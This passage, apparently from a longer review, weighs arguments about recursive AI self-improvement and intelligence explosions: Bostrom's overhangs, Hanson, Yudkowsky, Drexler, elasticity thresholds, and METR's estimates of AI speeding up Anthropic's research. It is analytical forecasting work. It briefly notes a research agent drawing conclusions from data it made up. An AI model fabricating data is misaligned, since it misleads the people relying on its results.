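Some readers doubted this route as soon as the book came out. They asked why a human-level system that read at enormous speed would not already have read most of the internet when it was weaker. They also argued that a project that could gain a lot from cheap extra hardware would probably have bought it already. One possible answer to the first objection was that systems might learn nothing from reading below some level of ability, so text would be of no use to them until the last moment. GPT-2 ruled that out by learning a great deal from text it understood poorly.

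Another critic objected to Bostrom's focus on reading time, arguing that progress depends on how long it takes to design a better system, and that reading quickly at the end does little to shorten that time. Training has since worked as the critic described. A large language model gets through trillions of words in weeks or months, close to the speed Bostrom imagined, but it is only as capable as its design and training allow.

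Robin Hanson's objection on Overcoming Bias concerned intelligence in general rather than reading. He thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, each of which somebody has to improve, so no single change would make a system smarter overall. He compares Bostrom's lone project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges "industry" by himself. Better software may well help to write better software, he argues, but it will help everyone else almost as much as the project that made it. Hanson also thought that good ideas mostly become useful only once hardware gets cheaper, which fits how much GPT-3 gained from being larger. But he expected software to take centuries to rival human abilities, which already looks far too slow.

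Some overhang remains even after models have read the library. Models still need far more text than people do to learn the same thing, so a system that learned as much from a textbook as a good student does could gain a lot by rereading the same material. Bostrom's condition about digesting the material may therefore still hold in part, though the remaining gain depends on someone first finding a better way for models to learn.

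Computing power is another possible overhang, because the chips that train a model can afterwards run very many copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This would raise optimization power very quickly. Unlike the gain from Bostrom's library, this one comes from more workers rather than better-informed ones, and early fluency does not rule it out.

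### From the village idiot to Einstein

In the same chapter, Bostrom quotes a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long expected a sudden intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought people wrongly put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, when the two are almost at the same point on a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and all possible minds. He imagined AI moving steadily up this scale while people went on calling it dumb because it could not speak fluent language or write science papers. It would then go from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month.

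Yudkowsky's argument combines a claim about what people notice with a claim about distance. The first claim was wrong because fluency arrived years before the other abilities he expected to come with it. People could talk to GPT-2's successors and watch them improve. If anything, fluent language made early models look more capable than they were, the opposite of the mistake he had warned about.

The claim about distance has held up better for some skills than for others. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who notes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by 2026 one had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours, a result OpenAI reported itself. Even so, that is quick progress, though about three years is much longer than a month. Models have also not crossed the human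 range in every skill at once, so a single scale describes them poorly. The agents that did all the engineering for two research papers in 2026 still made poor judgements about evidence that an ordinary research student might have avoided.

Yudkowsky has accepted part of this. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023, he said that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had expected this kind of technology to become. His concession concerns how far this method would go, and leaves open whether another could still advance quickly.

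### A translator is not an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer who had worked on the future of technology since the 1980s, offered an alternative to Bostrom's lone system. He expected AI to develop as a growing set of services, each doing a bounded job. Together they might do everything people can do, without any of them being an agent that pursues its own long-range goals.

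Translation was one of Drexler's examples. An excellent translator needs broad knowledge of the world, since the text may be about cooking or contract law. But the job ends when the translation is finished, and doing it well does not require long-term planning. So a system could be superhuman at a task that takes wide knowledge without being the kind of system that takes over its own development. Bostrom had thought an AI that understood language as well as an adult would be at most a very short step from general intelligence. Drexler's example shows how an AI could have broad knowledge without general ability.

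Drexler applied the same idea to self-improvement. Companies could automate AI research one task at a time, with different tools writing code, running experiments and checking results while people choose the goals. A whole organisation would then be improving AI, rather than one machine rewriting itself, and this is close to how AI companies now use their models. The idea of separate services has held up less well. A general-purpose model led the 2025 translation contest, and developers have turned such models into agents that work on one task for days. Drexler's distinction between a system that knows a great deal and one that has its own goals remains useful, but fewer products now fall clearly on one side of it.

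### Does the loop sustain itself?

Early fluent models trained on much of the available text, so a later system is less likely to gain suddenly from reading it for the first time. But fluency also let AI start helping with its own development, which raises optimization power, the effort applied to improving AI. Researchers can now try to measure how strong that effect is.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition that data could test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if more capable AI makes progress faster even when outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, stay fixed. Better algorithms can bring this about in two ways. They may directly make further improvements easier to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which then helps to find them. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one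 quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The elasticities along a chain multiply, and acceleration sustains itself if

(algorithms → new improvements) + (algorithms → AI capability) × (AI capability → new improvements) > 1

Suppose that making algorithms 1% more efficient directly raises the flow of new improvements by 0.3% and raises capability by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability raises the flow by 1%. The total effect on the flow is then 0.3% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.8%. Progress continues, but its growth rate falls unless the company adds people and chips. If AI were twice as useful in research, the total would be 1.3%, and each advance would bring the next one sooner.

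In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Such a machine might not, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of past progress on new progress is well below one.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They calculate that, to meet the condition, AI research would have to become at least 15% more productive for each extra point. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% a point, and rising. According to Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, five points on the index correspond to roughly a doubling of the length of task that a model can complete. Over those five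 points, research productivity would double at 15% a point and rise by about 54% at 9%.

The 9% is the weaker of the two figures because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster AI makes them, and speeding up individual engineers may not speed up the whole company. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but they do not rule it out for the near future.

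Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold and estimates that it would have to become five to ten times as strong. Going from 9% to 15% is less than a doubling, so either Naam is measuring something different or the estimates are as uncertain as both he and Cunningham's group say. His most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's own records of its research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the length of task at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Based on test scores, one would have expected around four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is large, though Naam accepts that the tasks are not comparable, and it would be overstated if staff sometimes stepped in to save time when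 the model could have finished by itself.

Naam wrote in September 2026, and the best evidence against him came in November, when METR's investigation of Anthropic put the company's progress since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in September, put the same speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 from the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results under other assumptions.

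| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including models Anthropic has not released | 1.9 times |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, counting every developer's models | 1.4 times |

The estimates rise partly because later ones include newer, unreleased models. The last row is relevant to Hanson's doubt that one project could pull far ahead of the rest. METR offers two possible reasons its figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

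METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR did not think these could explain why it has lasted. METR also cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

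None of this shows that the loop sustains itself in Cunningham's sense, which depends on what would happen if training compute stopped growing. Compute kept growing throughout. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, relays an objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, also find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

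Anthropic's own warning line is a doubled pace of progress. It differs from the other tests because it doesn't depend on what would happen with fixed inputs. Reaching it calls for extra safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that no current model had crossed its line. Eight days later, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a revised filing treated the line as crossed. Playtech adds that there is no evidence Anthropic has a system that can improve itself autonomously.

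### A threshold that may still lie ahead

People who expect an explosion can reply that the evidence so far comes from before it. A member of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wrote in a comment on Hyperdimensional that current systems at the time sped up AI research as a whole by less than 50%, because they could do only some parts of the work. On this view, the explosion begins once AI can do nearly all of it. The comment came before METR's report, which found a bigger speed-up, at least at one company. If METR is right, the forecast of a later explosion could still be right, but AI has already sped up research more than this group thought.

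Yudkowsky makes a related argument with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Human brains are not very different in kind from chimpanzee brains, yet people went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not. So a modest change can greatly change what a mind can do, and nobody knows where such changes lie for machines. This is possible, but the analogy doesn't give a date or a level of ability to watch for.

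*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the threshold more exactly, using a number like the one epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. The number compares how strongly each improvement feeds into the next with how quickly further progress gets harder, and the threshold is 1. At 0.8, an improvement worth 10 points leads to one worth 8 in the next round of development, then 6.4, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero, but they total 50 points, five times the first improvement alone. At 1.1, each gain is bigger than the last. The two cases look much alike in the early rounds, so a company could pass the threshold before anyone saw progress speed up, or progress quickly without passing it.

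According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026), Anthropic said in its 2 November filing that it had in the past been slow to notice a large increase in its research speed, and might be again.

Passing the threshold need not lead to an explosion either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which could cause a growth spurt that later stalls. Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose training a model takes two steps of 100 hours of computing each, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that step cuts the total from 200 hours to 110, but a second tenfold improvement saves only nine more. Some steps also have a hard limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it said it had changed its mind about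 this several times during the investigation and had no confidence in the conclusion.

Patel expects the loop to strengthen because AI research resembles mathematics, where models have made many easy gains through persistence. Naam agrees that AI will become superhuman at work a computer can check, but doubts that this will carry over to other work. They disagree about how much of AI research a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish abilities useful for improving algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy, so Patel could be right about the loop even if most other work changes more slowly.

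Cunningham and colleagues name a quantity that someone could track, the gain in research productivity for each point of capability, which makes their threshold easier to argue about than one with no stated location. To estimate this quantity properly, outsiders would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

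## How much should early fluency change one's view that AI can improve itself?

Outsiders have little data on how much AI speeds up its own development, so many people argue from language instead. Machines became fluent before they could do much else that people do, and these people infer that machines will learn to do AI research too. The strength of this argument depends on why language came early, because only some of the possible reasons apply to research.

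### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that people had already written an enormous amount of text. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira gave this reason for the success of speech recognition and translation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). Both tasks are harder than sorting documents by topic, but European Union translators and television captioners do them every day for their own purposes, and leave behind large collections of examples that a program can learn from.

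Research has left a more lopsided record. Papers are plentiful, but they mostly report the experiments that worked. They seldom describe the ideas researchers dropped after an afternoon, or how they decided that a surprising result was a mistake. If AI became fluent early because it had so much text to learn from, it should be good at writing code for standard experiments and poor at choosing experiments or giving up on them. The two agents that tried to answer unpublished research questions in 2026 failed in roughly this way. Records of failed work may become less scarce, because when staff do research through an AI agent, the company's logs include the false starts. Anthropic has used such logs to find moments when its researchers took a detour.

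Another explanation is that general methods improve with computing power whatever the task. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew this conclusion from seventy years of AI research. He argued that building human knowledge into a program helps at first but later holds it back, while search and learning keep improving as computers get cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, image recognition, and a 1970s speech recognition contest in which statistical programs beat programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

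*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) supports this with measurements from translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law of the amount of training data:

error ∝ (number of examples)^(−b)

If *b* were 0.2, each doubling of the data would cut the error by about 13%, and a thousandfold increase would cut it to a quarter. Better network designs lowered the error but did not seem to change *b*.

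Cheaper computing helped every kind of AI, so it does not explain why language came before folding laundry. Early fluency is therefore not enough reason to expect that cheaper computing will also let AI do research. The power law by which language models improve requires more examples as well as more computing, and examples of research judgement are lacking. Something else, such as an automatic score, would have to take their place.

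The last explanation is that people are bad at guessing what will be hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought evolution had refined the senses and movement over a billion years, while abstract reasoning was a recent ability that only seemed difficult.

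Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives another reason why intuitions about difficulty mislead. People call a task hard when some people are much better at it than others. Nearly everyone walks well, because natural selection has removed most of the variation, whereas a few mathematicians are many times as productive as the rest. Research is a recent skill at which people differ widely, so Erdil expects AI to automate its abstract reasoning early, including in AI research. The only obstacle he sees is a lack of good data, and companies could probably overcome it by paying people to produce data or by generating it artificially.

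The problem with the theory is that people can class language as either a recent skill or an old one. Erdil counts it as recent, so he finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots came before capable robots, but he wrote this two years after ChatGPT appeared. In 2014, Bostrom had grouped language with vision and movement.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, because those are the interesting ones. They ignore tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, and undeciphered scripts, which are hard for both. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the weaker claim that human and machine difficulty are not aligned. This seems right as far as anyone can tell, but it makes early fluency nearly useless for predicting how hard research will be for machines.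 Early fluency shows only that feeling research must be hard for machines is poor evidence that it is.

### What a computer can check

*Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) offers a better guide to which tasks AI will master next. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, which automated work that someone could specify as a fixed procedure, such as bookkeeping. AI systems automate work whose results someone can verify, because a network can then practise it. To practise, the network needs an environment where it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one.

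AI research contains tasks that meet all, some or none of these conditions.

| Task | Can start again? | Many cheap attempts? | Automatic score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make training code run faster | Yes | Yes | Yes, the running time |
| Find out whether a new design works in a very large model | Yes | No, each attempt may take months | Yes, test results |
| Choose a question worth a year's work | Hardly | No | No |

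Karpathy thinks that for work nobody can verify, AI has to rely on imitation, which he calls a weaker means, or on skills carried over from other tasks. Yet learning to predict text is a form of imitation, and it was enough to produce fluency. So verifiability does not explain why language came early, though it fits the quick improvement in mathematics and code that followed. In a year-end review that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy describes training on automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage that year.

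*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on LessWrong, argues instead that a task may look unverifiable only because models are still bad at it. Its author gave each of 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts to write code reproducing a published experiment. In the experiment, a small network learns to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels of an image, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the network picks the winner.

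Almost every attempt at the task failed until GPT-5, when most succeeded, but models had been meeting more of the 14 requirements for a correct solution since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the attempts were so far from correct that a checking program would have scored nearly all of them the same, so the task would have looked impossible to train on. The author suspects that the ability to come up with research ideas is also improving unnoticed.

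That may be so, but the experiment was already published, so the author knew what a correct version had to contain. Nobody can write such a list for a question that is still open. Even so, part of research judgement may be easier to score than Karpathy's division suggests. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that rubrics, or written lists of criteria, have extended this kind of training to medical reasoning and scientific question answering. One of the failed research agents drew conclusions from data it had made up, and a rubric could easily include a penalty for that. It is much harder to imagine a rubric for judging whether an untried idea is promising.

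### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much difference the choice of explanation makes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI can automate its own research, which is odds of 2 to 3. She then learns that machines became fluent early. To update, she multiplies the odds by a ratio:

P(early fluency, if AI can automate its research) / P(early fluency, if it cannot)

A ratio of 2 makes the odds 4 to 3, or about 57%, while a ratio of 1.2 makes them 2.4 to 3, or about 44%. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, but the explanations give reasons to raise or lower the ratio.

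| Why language came early | Chance of early fluency if AI can automate its research | Chance if it cannot | Ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People had written so much text | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 44% |
| General methods improve with computing power | 60% | 30% | 2 | 57% |
| Recent human skills are easy for machines | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Human and machine difficulty are unrelated | 50% | 50% | 1 | 40% |

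If language models became fluent because the internet supplied so much text, early fluency should only slightly raise one's estimate that AI can improve itself, because there would be just as much text even if machines could never do research. If they became fluent because of general methods, the estimate should rise more, because a method too weak for research might well have been too weak for language. The recent-skills version of Moravec's view supports an increase between these two, and the weaker version supports no change.

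Anyone who raises her estimate to 57% because fluency came early should have been ready to lower it, to about 28% on the same numbers, if fluency had come late.

Two mistakes would exaggerate the update. The first is to count fluency twice. A person who settled on 40% in 2026 already knew about ChatGPT, so her figure should already reflect it. The second is to treat fluency as independent of stronger evidence. Agents that write most of a company's code are much more direct evidence about AI research than fluent prose is. Once she has taken the agents into account, the likelihood ratio for fluency should be close to 1, because their work already provides most of the evidence about research that fluency could.

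### Sceptics and optimists

A blunter argument skips the explanations. Sceptics such as Larson, Landgrebe and Smith were wrong about conversation, so they are probably wrong about self-improvement.

This argument relies on a selective record. A prediction that machines will never do something makes the news when it fails, but no single event can prove it right. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* mentions predicting stock prices and identifying hit songs as problems on which AI has made essentially no progress. Sceptics have been right about those problems so far, but hardly anyone remembers their predictions.

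Optimists have a bad record too. RAND's panel expected automatic translators by 1972, and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines could do any work a man could do. Someone could just as easily argue from these errors that optimists are wrong about AI research now. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029, which Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes, is not due for a few more years.

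Early fluency weakens an argument against self-improvement if that argument rests on the same reason as a failed prediction about language. Larson argued that machines cannot guess at explanations, which would stop them from both holding a conversation and doing science, so his being wrong about conversation weakens his case about science. Robin Hanson's doubt that one project could get ahead of all the others never depended on language, so fluency does not weaken it.

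People who now doubt that AI can do research often point to what current agents get wrong. Those mistakes are better evidence than an argument from principle, but they can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a 2013 study in which Frey and Osborne thought automation would depend on whether programmers could plan for every contingency. Later methods of training neural networks removed that requirement.

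### Hofstadter and Sutton

Douglas Hofstadter, who had once predicted that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, publicly changed his mind about AI in 2023. In an interview posted that June and excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he had first learned about computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. Making such rigid machines behave fluidly had seemed to him hundreds of years away. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, translated between languages, and answered difficult questions in ordinary prose. He now thought AI might surpass people in five years, in twenty, or at some time he could not guess, and this terrified him.

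Language models also surprised him because information in them flows in only one direction, and he had never imagined that deep thinking could come from such a network. He concluded that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had supposed when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. (Readers of the excerpts pointed out that a model does reread its own output at every step, which gives it a loop of a kind.)

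Hofstadter had good reason to revise his forecast by more than the calculation above suggests. His estimate of hundreds of years rested on the belief that fluid behaviour was far off, and fluent machines refuted that belief directly. But according to the post's introduction, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so language models cannot have been the only cause. He still thought it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities on it, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023).

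Language models surprised Sutton too, but he still thinks they are a dead end. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language had "seemed different" from other problems and that neural networks handled it impressively well. But he argues that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen if they act. In his view, they also have no goal in the world, so nothing defines a right answer for them, and they do not change when events surprise them.

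This complicates the second explanation of why language came early, because Sutton, who wrote its best-known statement, does not regard language models as a clear example of it. They use massive computation, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He thinks AI can go a long way by learning from experience, but doubts that language models will be the systems that do it.

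Patel replied that learning from text gives a model reasonable first guesses, so it gets some answers right and developers can then train it on the results of its own attempts. He pointed out that models trained this way had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because finding a proof is a clear goal and the consequences can be calculated, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. Much AI research is empirical, since nobody can calculate in advance how a large network will behave after training. An agent can find out by running the experiment, but its underlying model stays the same until its developers retrain it.
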